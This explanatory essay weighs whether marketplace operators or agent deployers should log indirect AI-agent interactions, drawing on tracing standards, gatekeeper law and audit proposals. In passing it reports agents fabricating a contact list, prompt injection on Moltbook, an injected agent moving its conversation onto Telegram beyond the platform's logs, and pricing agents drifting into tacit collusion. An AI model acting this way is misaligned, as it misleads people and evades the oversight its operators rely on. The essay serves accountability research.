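# Who should record how AI agents affect one another through shared environments: operators or agents?

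## Agents that meet through a shared environment, and who could record it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, acts using its tools, observes the result and repeats. Agents can affect one another directly, when one calls another or sends it a message. They can also do so without any contact, when one changes stored data, such as a price, a database row, a file or a web page, and another later reads it.

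For example, two companies might sell the same kettle on an online marketplace, each using an agent to set its price. The first company's agent cuts its price from $40 to $36. Five minutes later, the rival's agent runs its regular check of competing listings, finds the $36 price and lowers its own to $35. The first company's log records its price change and the marketplace's confirmation. The rival's log records the lookup, the price it found and its own price change. It may also include the name of the shop that charged $36, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent set that price, or why. The agents sent each other no messages, so neither log contains any.

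The marketplace here is a *shared environment*, meaning a system that several agents can read from and write to. Its prices are *shared state*, which is data that one agent can change and another can see. A *write* changes shared state, for example by setting a price, placing an order or editing a page. A *read* takes information from shared state without changing it. An interaction is *indirect* when one agent influences another through shared state, with no message or call between them. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the shared environment, and the reads and writes pass through its systems. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that runs an agent and is responsible for it. Each kettle seller is a deployer in this case.

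*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction, between an agent's deployer and the "provider" of a tool or service that the agent uses. According to the paper, the deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while the provider sees only those that involve its own service.

Agents already interact indirectly where nobody planned it. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on talks with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another. But agents that work for different people in the same firm still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Major retailers also use pricing agents that respond to competitors'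 live prices many times a day.

One of their cases comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in the shared file system. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the contents while humans told them there were none. A record of messages would have included the one that started the error, but it would have missed much of the spread, which happened through the file.

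### Why the usual record of calls stops at a stored value

Software engineers have a standard way to trace one program or agent's effect on another, provided that the first directly calls the second. This method produces a *call chain*, a linked record of the calls. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, compare it to parcel tracking, in which many depots handle a package and anyone with the scans can reconstruct its journey from the number on its label.

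In software the label is a trace ID, which stays the same for all the work that belongs to one request. Each piece of that work gets its own record, a *span*, with a start time, an end time and an ID. When service A calls service B, A sends the trace ID and its own span's ID. B opens a span under the same trace ID and records A's span as the parent. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*, a guide from the open-source project whose tracing tools many companies use, gives the example of a shop's front end that asks a product catalogue for details. The shared trace ID links the two services' separate records.

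*Trace Context* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, sets a common format for the label. The label is a request header named traceparent, with two hexadecimal digits for the version, 32 for the trace, 16 for the caller's span and two for flags. A span with no parent is a root, where a chain begins.

All of this depends on the label travelling with the work, and even inside one company it often fails to. Dang's team, engineers at TikTok and its sister company Douyin Vision, took a snapshot of their own systems in July 2025. Of 1,133 services, 673 had at least one point where the work continued without the label. Users noticed nothing because the requests still succeeded, but the later work appeared in the record as a new root that belonged to no request.

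A stray root by itself is weak evidence of a lost label. The team inspected 1,088 of them and found that 15.6% continued a request but had lost their label, while 53.3% had no user request behind them or ran separately on purpose. Backstitch, the team's repair system, settles doubtful cases by replaying the workload and comparing the result with an idle system. It then changes the code at the faulty handoff. In a group of 240 repaired calls, the break rate fell from 90.46% to 4.69%.

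That remedy works only if one company can inspect and rerun all the code involved, and if there is a handoff to repair. Neither condition holds for the kettle sellers. Their agents produce two complete call chains. One runs from the first seller's agent to the marketplace and ends when the marketplace confirms the new price. The other starts five minutes later, with its own trace ID, when the rival's agent begins its scheduled check. The only link between them is the number 36 in a database, stored in a price field that has no place for a label.

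Tracing tools can handle some delayed work. One program may put a job in a queue for another to pick up later, and the two may not know each other because a messaging system stands between them. *Spanergy* (2026) explains that engineers then join the two records with a "span link" instead of a parent entry. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes the same device for operations that start at an unpredictable time. The link works because the message carries the sender's ID and the receiver's job exists only because of that message. A price carries no such ID, and thousands of agents may read it, or none. The rival's agent would also have checked the price even if nothing had changed.

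An operator could try to close the gap by storing the writer's ID with each value and giving it to every reader. But an agent that reads 200 prices before setting one would then have 200 candidate parents. Dang and colleagues similarly note that a batch of work serving several requests has no single parent. Companies also have reason not to share these labels. OpenTelemetry suggests that firms may not want to send their tracing data to external services, since it can reveal how their systems work. It also advises caution with tracing data from outsiders, who may forge it.

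Both agents dealt with the marketplace, and only its systems handled both the write and the read five minutes later. The case for having operators keep the record starts from this fact, although a read that follows a write does not by itself establish that the second agent reacted to what the first wrote.

### What passes through four kinds of operator

An exchange runs an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. Every order, amendment, cancellation and trade goes through its systems and can be traced to a member firm, though the client behind that firm may be harder to identify. The exchange therefore handles writes routinely, but it has less information about reads. It typically sends prices to all subscribers at once, so it knows who receives them but not which quote prompted a particular algorithm to act. Similar venues exist outside share trading. Reid and colleagues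 mention automated bidding by a large battery in South Australia, and advertising exchanges whose auctions clear in milliseconds.

An online marketplace or platform receives listings, price changes and purchases from registered accounts. It also receives the page and data requests that agents make to check other sellers' prices. If an agent signs in, the operator can tie its price check to an account. If the agent visits the public page anonymously, or its deployer buys price data from a firm that collects it, the operator has only a page view with no name attached. The marketplace is also a participant, because sellers' pricing agents compete against its ranking algorithm as well as against each other, as Reid and colleagues observe.

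A database host stores the data that other companies' applications run on. It is well placed to record writes, because most databases can export each change as it happens. Reads are harder to record: *Apiary* (2022), which describes a system for running application code close to its database, reports that existing databases had no built-in way to capture them, and that they are so numerous that recording them may add more overhead. The system kept reads in a buffer in server memory and copied them out periodically, so a crash could lose the latest ones unless the developer accepted a slower buffer on disk.

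*Transactions Make Debugging Easy* (2022) describes TROD, a layer added between an application and its database that records which request read or wrote which data items, in tables that developers can search. But TROD also monitors the application's request handlers, which a host that sees only the database cannot do. Such a host may find that every query arrives under one account belonging to the application, with no sign of which agent prompted it. Reid and colleagues list shared credentials of this kind among the reasons investigators fail to trace an action to the person or organisation responsible.

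A social site handles posts, edits, votes and follows, as well as accounts' requests to load one another's posts, so its operator can record them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows why such records are useful and where they can fail. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to obey. Sixty of these were duplicate posts from one actor, which the site's operator could find in its own data. An organisation whose agent obeyed one of the posts might notice only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request. However, security researchers found that Moltbook let people alter existing posts without logging in, and they could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. The operator's log would therefore not show who made an edit without logging in, and it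 could make one person with many accounts look like many people.

In all four cases, the operator's ordinary business lets it track writes better than reads. The operator may also know which account acted without knowing which agent used it or whose agent it was. The usual remedy for this second problem is an *agent identifier*, a label that ties an action to a particular agent and to the person or organisation responsible. Operators would have to require identifiers, since few agents carry one by default.

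### Where an operator exists to take on a duty

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum of common rules that binds any two agents that interact.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent in the system and can set the rules for all of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept the same rules, either agreed among themselves or set by a mediating party such as a marketplace. In *open environments*, no authority governs all the participants, and common rules apply only to those who volunteer to follow them. A deployer can change tiers without meaning to. For example, a customer-service agent designed for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an agent instead.

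In the singular tier, one organisation is both operator and deployer, so it can decide internally what to record and whether to use operator logs or deployer logs. A federated environment with a mediating party, such as a marketplace or exchange, is the clearest candidate for a legal or contractual duty to keep records. The mediating party is separate from the deployers, already sets conditions of entry, and handles the reads and writes on its own machines. Where partners have made their own agreement, one of them or a hired host may run the shared system, or they may share only a message format. The partners would then have to appoint a record-keeper.

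According to the paper, open environments such as the web as a whole have no platform between the participants, so by default there is no place from which to watch all the agents and no organisation to maintain the equipment.

However, the tiers do not correspond exactly to whether an environment has an operator. Reid and colleagues use Moltbook as an example in their chapters on both federated governance and open environments. Their tiers depend on shared rules, whereas a duty to keep records requires only an organisation whose systems carry the traffic. Even a site that admits any agent and enforces almost no rules has a company running its servers, and a legislator could require that company to keep records even if the agents have agreed to nothing.

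### The question and three answers

The matter to settle has four parts: who records indirect interactions, what they record, who may look, and for how long the records last.

Whoever keeps the record must decide whether to log only writes or reads as well, and how firmly each entry should identify an agent. Access to the records can be partial. Chan and colleagues distinguish summary statistics, records stripped of names and fully identifiable records. They also separate a right to see everything from a right to run approved searches or to request particular entries for a stated reason. They observe that harm may surface long after an agent has stopped running, which is a reason to keep logs well past that point. Business customers often want short retention or none, and AI companies have responded with services that delete an agent's inputs and outputs or never store them.

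*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted, including the actors, data and approvals involved. According to the paper, this aim conflicts with the principle of collecting and storing as little data as possible, and engineering alone is unlikely to resolve the conflict. Someone has to decide how much data exposure to accept for the sake of accountability.

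There are three views on who should keep the record. One is that operators should, because only their systems handle both the write and the read. Another is that deployers should, because they can log what an agent took in, how it reasoned and what it did next, and could combine their records after something has gone wrong. The third is that nobody should keep a comprehensive record, because the expense and danger of holding so much information about so many businesses and people outweigh what investigators would learn from it. Sceptics who hold this third view can still support some oversight. Chan and colleagues distinguish logging from real-time monitoring, in which an operator or deployer checks activity as it happens and need not store it, and they would reserve the most detailed collection for high-risk activities such as financial trading.

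## The case for making operators keep the record

The case for making operators keep the record rests on four claims. Only the operator handles every party's actions on the shared state. Its record doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever is under suspicion. Requiring an operator to keep the record covers every agent that uses its environment, including agents that individuals run for themselves. Recording the traffic should add little expense because it already passes through the operator's machines.

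### What the operator alone can see

Suppose the two kettle sellers' agents stop undercutting each other, and over a few months both prices climb from $35 to $50. Nobody told the agents to coordinate, but each has found that its rival matches any cut and often follows a rise. In each seller's log, every price change looks reasonable on its own. The marketplace has both price histories and can compare them.

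Reid and colleagues use a similar example, and call the problem a "population-scale monitoring gap". An organisation can observe everything its own agents do and still miss a wider pattern they are part of. They propose *population-level monitoring*, in which the marketplace or platform examines all the agents' behaviour together for synchronised price moves, mutually reinforcing bids, and matching responses from supposedly independent participants. In their example, this is a backstop in case checks on the agents' written reasoning miss the collusion. The marketplace detects the matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents from trading.

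They propose the same kind of monitoring for markets that become unstable. For example, thousands of shoppers' agents might switch to the cheapest energy supplier at once. That supplier would then raise its price, and the agents would all move to the next one, which would do the same. A single shopper's agent cannot detect this cycle from its own purchases.

The point extends beyond prices. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a database that many agents write to and search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. They suggest charging a higher fee for writes that are more similar to existing entries, so that a submission that is 95% redundant would cost a lot. Calculating the fee requires every participant's entries, which normally only the organisation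 running the database has.

However, an operator sees only what happens on its own service. A kettle seller may also trade on its own website, buy rivals' prices from a data firm and charge the same price everywhere. Agents can also leave a monitored environment. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then answered messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram, which the original platform's logs would not cover.

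Defenders of operator logs can reply that an incomplete record is still the best place to start. Even if it doesn't show why an agent acted, investigators can use it to find who might be able to explain. A competition authority with the marketplace's price history, for example, can ask two particular sellers for their agents' logs from particular hours instead of guessing which of thousands of sellers to ask.

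### Whose honesty the record depends on

A deployer that holds the only log of its agent's conduct can alter it, lose it or never create it. This may not matter much after an ordinary accident, when the deployer often wants to find the fault too. But Reid and colleagues point out that the deployer usually profits from collusion while its customers pay. They want the shared rules to require deployers to monitor their agents, since sellers who benefit from high prices have little reason to do so voluntarily. The marketplace operator records the prices regardless of the sellers' motives.

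But the marketplace may have its own interests, since it may sell kettles itself and a percentage commission brings in more money when prices are higher. *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (Martin, 2021) reports that Amazon earned $80.44 billion in 2020 from fees for services to outside sellers. Reid and colleagues treat a platform that introduces its own agents as simply another participant. That may be sensible for analysing the agents' behaviour, but if such a platform kept the record, one participant in a dispute would hold the evidence about the others.

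One partial safeguard is a log that nobody can change without leaving traces. Tomašev and colleagues propose recording agents' transactions and decisions in an append-only ledger, where entries can be added but not removed. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, which is a short string of characters computed from that entry's data. Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and updating entry 501 to match breaks the match with entry 502.

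An operator with the only copy could still recompute every later hash and hide the change, so someone else, such as a regulator or the sellers, has to hold a recent hash for comparison. Even then, the chain protects only what the operator put into it. If the marketplace never records a price change by its own agent, the ledger will still be consistent. Sellers could detect missing entries for their own writes because they have the marketplace's confirmations, but they have no confirmations for the marketplace's writes.

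### One duty for many agents

Those who run agents range from large retailers to hobbyists. Chan and colleagues note that anyone can download a model and run it on their own hardware, or build an agent from several companies' systems so that no company has the full picture. Someone with bad intentions might do this to avoid detection. A logging duty on AI companies would miss these agents, and a duty on each individual owner would be hard to enforce. Yet even a home-made agent must send the marketplace a request to change a price there.

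Chan and colleagues also consider oversight by the firms that rent out computing power. These firms would mainly notice large deployments, because those use a lot of computing. An agent that sets prices for one small shop might go unnoticed, although its price changes would still pass through the marketplace.

Amazon's sellers can be hard to trace, as owners are on Moltbook. Martin describes how Heather Oberdorf lost the sight in her left eye when a dog collar she had bought through Amazon snapped. The outside vendor that sold it had stopped trading on the site, and neither she nor Amazon could find it. Even a complete log of the vendor's activity would have led to an account whose owner nobody could trace.

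Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to have an identifier before it could enter the market. The identifier would be a cryptographic key, listed in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Agents created by other agents would also need to be tied to a verified owner. Operators are well placed to enforce this rule because they can refuse requests that don't comply.

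Someone still has to issue the identifiers. Reid and colleagues observe that a commercial agent platform can issue them to its own agents but has no incentive to do so for agents it doesn't control, and that agents people host themselves have no comparable issuer. A marketplace could verify owners itself, as it may already do for sellers. It could also require identifiers only for writes, so casual visitors wouldn't need them, but many price checks would remain anonymous.

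### How much extra the recording costs

Operators already keep logs for their own purposes. Chan and colleagues expect providers of services that agents use to have strong incentives to do this, because logs help them improve their interfaces and prevent abuse. A legal duty would therefore add only the cost of what investigators need beyond the logs operators would keep anyway, which may include reads, verified identities and years of storage.

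Reads could account for most of that cost. If a marketplace had 10,000 pricing agents, and each checked 200 prices every five minutes and changed one price an hour, they would make 240,000 writes and look up 576 million prices a day. Recording one line per check instead of one per price would reduce the lines for reads to 2.88 million a day, but the operator would then need a way to work out later which 200 prices each check returned.

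This makes the claim of low cost fairly convincing for writes but much less so for a full record of reads. Costs rise again when a record has to combine data from several operators, and regulators badly underestimated the running costs of the audit trail for US share trading. Requiring detail only where the stakes are high could limit the expense. Chan and colleagues cite the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, which collects identifying details on traders whose volume exceeds a set level so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A marketplace's duty to record such detail could similarly begin at a certain number of price changes or sales. Deployers could try to stay below the threshold by splitting their activity between accounts, so the rule would also require checks on who owns the accounts.

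### Who would hold the record under existing proposals

Neither of the two proposals for AI agents makes the operator solely responsible for the log. Under Reid and colleagues' proposal, the platform runs population-level monitoring and can halt trading. To make it possible to reconstruct a particular incident, each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system links these records. Reid and colleagues present these controls as options and make no policy recommendations, so they are not advocating a legal duty on operators.

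Their monitoring would nevertheless produce part of an operator log. A marketplace can't compare months of price changes unless it has stored them. If it suspends a seller's agent for collusion, it also needs to keep the evidence in case the seller disputes the decision.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a ledger but don't specify who should keep it. The ledger would be part of a market insulated from the open internet, where agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways. The market is meant to guard against "patchwork AGI", a scenario in which many limited agents together achieve general intelligence. Some organisation would have to run the market's directory and gateways, and it would be the obvious choice to keep the ledger. But Tomašev and colleagues also want independent bodies to oversee the market, and they warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could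 capture its central infrastructure for their own ends.

The ledger would also be more than an operator log, because it would include decisions as well as transactions. For investigations, the paper calls for standardised logs that cover prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment. Deployers would have to supply the prompts, since a marketplace never receives them.

### When the law gives an intermediary a duty

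Legal scholars have a well-developed theory of when to make one party answer for preventing another's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who could refuse to approve a fraudulent client's accounts is a typical example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it:

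1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
2. The gatekeeper's private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as honest clients whose dealings with the gatekeeper become more difficult.

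A duty to keep records is milder than a gatekeeper's duty. Kraakman's gatekeepers might report wrongdoing to the authorities, refuse to deal with suspect customers or supervise their clients closely. An operator that only keeps records doesn't have to do any of these things. Its records make it easier to identify and penalise the wrongdoer directly. This changes the third condition, because the operator needs to record misconduct reliably but not to stop it.

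A marketplace meets the conditions fairly well. On the first condition, Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, argue that people who cause harm through platforms are often hard to identify, beyond the reach of national courts or unable to pay. In one of Martin's cases, a court ordered a helmet manufacturer to pay $1.9 million to the family of a motorcyclist who had died. As of August 2018 the manufacturer had not paid, and the family's settlement with Amazon was $5,000.

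On the second condition, Spier and Van Loo accept that platforms have some reason to protect their users, who might otherwise leave. That incentive weakens when users can't detect the harm, and a kettle buyer can't tell that a $50 price is the result of collusion. The law can also discourage operators from looking. Zittrain recounts two US defamation cases from the 1990s. The online service CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed it couldn't screen what users uploaded and had no reason to know what it contained. A court held Prodigy, which did screen posts, to a publisher's stricter standard. Congress later overrode the Prodigy ruling, but fear of similar liability could still lead a marketplace to avoid keeping logs that would show what it knew, unless the law required it to keep them.

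The third condition shows why recording is an easier duty than prevention. According to Martin, Amazon removed some unsafe or mislabelled products after a newspaper investigation, and many were back within two weeks. Amazon failed to keep them out, but a log would have captured each new listing. On the fourth condition, Spier and Van Loo argue that automated monitoring has made detection feasible for platforms, though they discuss harmful products and content, not a record of every price check.

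The case for a duty on a database host is weaker. Its direct customers are mostly businesses that it can identify and bill, and they can ask for better logs and pay for them. Spier and Van Loo concede that market forces may be enough where customers are sophisticated and business practices are transparent. The host may also be unable to tell which agent is behind an application's queries, and a customer who dislikes the recording can move the database to its own servers.

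The main reason to consider a duty to keep records is that agents can harm outsiders. For example, one company's agent might corrupt a row in a shared booking database, and another company's agent might read it and cancel a traveller's room. The traveller has no contract with the database's host and can't demand better logs. Spier and Van Loo think the case for platform liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders like this. Even so, the company that runs the booking application is usually better placed to keep the record than the host that stores its data, because it admits the agents and can require each to have its own account.

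*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) raises a more general difficulty. Gatekeeper rules add to the liability of the wrongdoers themselves, and are justified only if the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to show. For agents in shared environments, the obvious alternative is to make deployers keep logs and produce them after an incident. An operator's record is clearly better when deployers profit from staying silent, as in collusion, but its advantage is smaller after an accident that the deployers want to explain.

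## The case for records kept by deployers and joined afterwards

The main alternative is for each deployer to log its own agent, and for investigators to combine the logs when something goes wrong. An operator can record that one seller's price fell five minutes after another's, but only the deployer can record what information the agent was using when it changed the price.

### What the deployer alone can record

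Suppose the agent that cut its kettle price to $35 had three sources that morning: the rival's $36 listing, a price feed from a data firm, and a supplier's email offering a discount. Its instructions were to stay within a dollar of the cheapest rival as long as its margin stayed above 10%. The deployer's log can hold all of this, along with the agent's written reasoning. The marketplace has a record of only two price changes and perhaps a page view. If the agent was passing on the supplier's discount, its price cut would still look like a reaction to the rival in the marketplace's record.

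The instructions also matter for deciding who is at fault. A competition authority would want to know whether a seller told its agent to follow rivals' price rises or the agent arrived at that strategy by itself. The instructions in the deployer's log could settle this.

The agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's account of its plans can differ from the strategy it acts on, though they still consider these notes one of the best tools for understanding a decision. Investigators would need to check a note about a supplier's discount against the inputs in the same log.

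It is also arguably fair to give deployers this duty, since they chose to run the agent, wrote its instructions and can switch it off. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes a California law that supports this argument. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A deployer that can't blame its agent has a reason to keep evidence of what it told the agent to do, at least when it expects the evidence to help.

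Finally, no single body would hold everyone's data. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that having each participant record its own behaviour limits how much anyone must trust a single point. A break-in at one seller would expose that seller's plans, whereas a break-in at a central store might expose the plans of thousands.

Even people who run agents at home could keep such a log. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that individuals are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own machines, and presents a program called PunkGo that keeps one. PunkGo sorts actions into four kinds: observe, create, mutate and execute. Because observing counts as an action, the log can include reads as well as writes. In Zhang's tests, the program handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of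 less than 1.3 milliseconds. It prevents an agent from altering its own history. But an owner with full control of the computer could stop the program and rebuild the log, so the log offers little assurance when the owner is the suspect.

### Where current rules put the duty

The EU AI Act divides logging duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers for the logs under their control. A small firm that rents an agent hosted by someone else may control very few of the agent's logs.

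None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, days before many were due to start. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

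Even then, the Act will miss many indirect interactions. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that assesses loan applicants would usually need logs, but one that prices kettles would not. The Act also doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so it would not cover most hobbyists. Where the duty applies, keeping logs for six months may not be enough. If two agents' prices rise gradually for eight months before anyone complains, both deployers could lawfully have deleted their logs of how the rise began.

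The three articles concern what one system records and who keeps those records. They don't require a deployer to make its log compatible with anyone else's.

International guidance from 2026 deals with agents more directly and divides the work further. Agent developers build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect it from tampering and monitor the results. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that assigns tasks and coordinates the agents, is responsible for keeping their logs coherent across organisations.

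The two kettle sellers chose their agents independently, and no orchestration layer coordinates the agents. Under this division of duties, each seller answers for its own log, but nobody has to make sure the logs can be joined. The marketplace could do this, but it doesn't direct the sellers' agents, so this would be a new duty for operators.

Srinivasan's proposal has a similar limit. She wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would state which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. She worries that a company's agent may pass work to a second company's agent, which calls a third, until the original deployer no longer knows which agents are working on its behalf. Her rule would help in that case, but neither kettle seller would have to log anything, because a price cut that another agent happens to read is not a handoff.

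### Joining logs that stop at the company boundary

The main objection to deployer logs is that each one covers only the organisation's own systems. Reid and colleagues call the result a *broken attribution chain*, in which every organisation can log its own agents but investigators can't join the records across organisations. In the earlier example of the shared booking database, the first company's log contains a routine update to a row, and the second company's contains a lookup and a hotel room cancellation. Neither log shows that the second agent read what the first had written.

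Reid and colleagues think organisations can repair the chain if they accept common rules. Besides signed records and a shared identity system, they propose a shared log that reveals tampering. Investigators would also need a rule for deciding which entries belong together.

Every log has to use names that the other participants can check. Reid and colleagues want lasting identifiers that distinguish each running copy of an agent, since a seller might run ten copies of the same pricing agent with different instructions.

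This doesn't require a central registry. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system in which each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. An agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so nobody can simply choose another agent's identifier. Other participants reject any certificate that an organisation issues for another organisation's agent.

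Each participant then uses a private key to add a cryptographic signature to the record of its own agents' actions. Nobody else can produce that signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

If deployers only signed their records, one could wait until a dispute began and then sign a convenient version of events. To prevent this, participants register their records in a common log soon after making them, before they know which entries will matter. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let participants register only a hash and keep the underlying record themselves.

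The log's keeper can arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*, the structure that PunkGo uses. The keeper hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, a participant supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the root without needing to see any other entry. With 10,000 entries, the proof takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, which is the size Zhang reports.

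To join records of direct calls, Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend the trace label that software engineers already use so that it also carries the agent's identity, the person it acts for and its permissions. Investigators could then gather every record with the same trace ID. The kettle agents never share a trace ID, so investigators would need some other common reference to join their logs.

One option is for the marketplace to number each version of a listing's price and return that number with the price. The first seller would log that it created version 812 of its listing, and the rival would log that it read version 812. An investigator could then match the two entries even if the companies' clocks were out of sync. The marketplace wouldn't have to store reads, but it would have to issue the numbers. An agent that bought its prices from a data firm might never receive them. The participants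 would also have to agree on who could demand the logs, how quickly a deployer had to produce them, and how long everyone had to keep them.

Joined logs can't settle every case. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures of record-keeping from *diffuse causation*, where harm results from many reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. They conclude that investigators can attribute such harm only to the participating agents as a group. The rise in kettle prices from $35 to $50 could be an example. Complete logs would help an authority rule out an instruction to collude, but they might not identify a seller to blame.

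### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved a record and that nobody has altered it since. Reid and colleagues add that it commits the participant to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove the action took place. This commitment is still useful because investigators can later disprove a false entry that a seller has signed, though a seller that leaves out an entry gives them no statement to disprove.

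A signature also doesn't identify the software using the key. In one test, Nguyen and Husain replaced an agent's approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo without changing the agent's key or certificate. Checking identity and certificates stopped none of the 75 attempts, while comparing the running model with the approved one stopped them all. Between organisations, however, this comparison relies on a report from the machine that runs the agent, and a deployer that controls the machine could falsify the report.

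When one agent calls another, both deployers should have a record of the same message. Investigators can compare the two logs, which partly protects against false or missing entries. They can't do this when agents interact indirectly. The kettle sellers' logs, for example, have no event in common. If the rival removes its price check from its log before signing, only a record from the marketplace could reveal the omission.

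### Two designs and what they capture

Kühlewind and Birkholz, engineers at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, first published their architecture in May 2026 as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* and revised it in September. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is a long way from becoming a standard. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for an IETF session to form a working group, lists only a possible candidate under open-source implementations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

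The architecture has four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts, replies and approvals. Action records cover calls to tools and services, delegation records cover authority that one party passes to another, and authorization transition records cover changes in what an agent may do. In one of the draft's examples, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The traveller's own agent, the booking agency's and the airline's all handled the booking, and the linked records would help show which was at fault.

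Agent Trust Infrastructure is a working prototype from two researchers at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona. It checks each request before an agent acts on it and logs every database read or write it allows.

| | Agent auditing architecture | Agent Trust Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Fields for each action | Event ID, trace ID and ID of the preceding event; time; agent; person it acts for; service and operation; chain of delegation; permissions and their expiry | Agent ID; model; time; tool; hash of the tool's arguments; hash of the previous entry; signature |
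| Who holds the records | An audit store separate from the agent, run by an independent party or by the deployer | Each organisation, for actions on its own systems |
| What the designers tested | Nothing yet; the field names are placeholders | Attacks on simulated organisations, the time each check takes, and edits to the log |

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid, and ran their attacks on two of them. With all the blocking checks on, the share of attacks that failed rose from 43% to 84%. That figure measures prevention, though, and their test of the log was much shorter. The verification step caught changes to any logged field and a forged signature. It missed deletions from the end of the log, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. They also acknowledge that anyone with an organisation's signing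 key could write a different history that would pass every check.

Their simulation also did not test joining separate logs, which is the hardest part of the case for deployer records. The design calls for one log per organisation, but all eight simulated organisations ran in a single process and wrote to one shared log.

Under Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, a price check by the rival kettle seller's agent would produce a record, because the agent has to call the marketplace. But the record would not mention the first seller's price cut. The sample fields name the service and the operation but not the item or the price, and Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend storing a tool's output as a hash. An investigator would need an exact copy of the marketplace's reply to confirm that it had included the $36 price.

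The September version adds an option in which each agent sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already have. The kettle agents have no such connection, so this option wouldn't help them.

Agent Trust Infrastructure would capture more. If one agent changes a student's record and another organisation's agent later asks to see it, the organisation that holds the record logs both actions, and the second entry identifies the requesting agent. But the log stores the tools' arguments only as hashes and omits the results. An update reading "Mark Sam Rivera as graduated" and a later search for "Sam Rivera" produce unrelated hashes. An investigator could guess the search term, hash it and look for a match, but couldn't tell from the log alone that both entries concerned the same student.

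The prototype's rules also exclude the situation in the kettle example. Outside organisations may read a partner's data but never write to it, and each agent has a private database that others can reach only by asking that agent. A marketplace would have to relax the rule against writing before any seller could change a price.

Both designs also rely on parties other than deployers. In Agent Trust Infrastructure, the organisation that owns the data logs who read it, which makes that organisation the operator for those reads. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record each request as it arrives, so that auditors don't have to accept the agent's own account. They concede that their architecture has no solution for a service that refuses.

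## What a log of reads and writes can show

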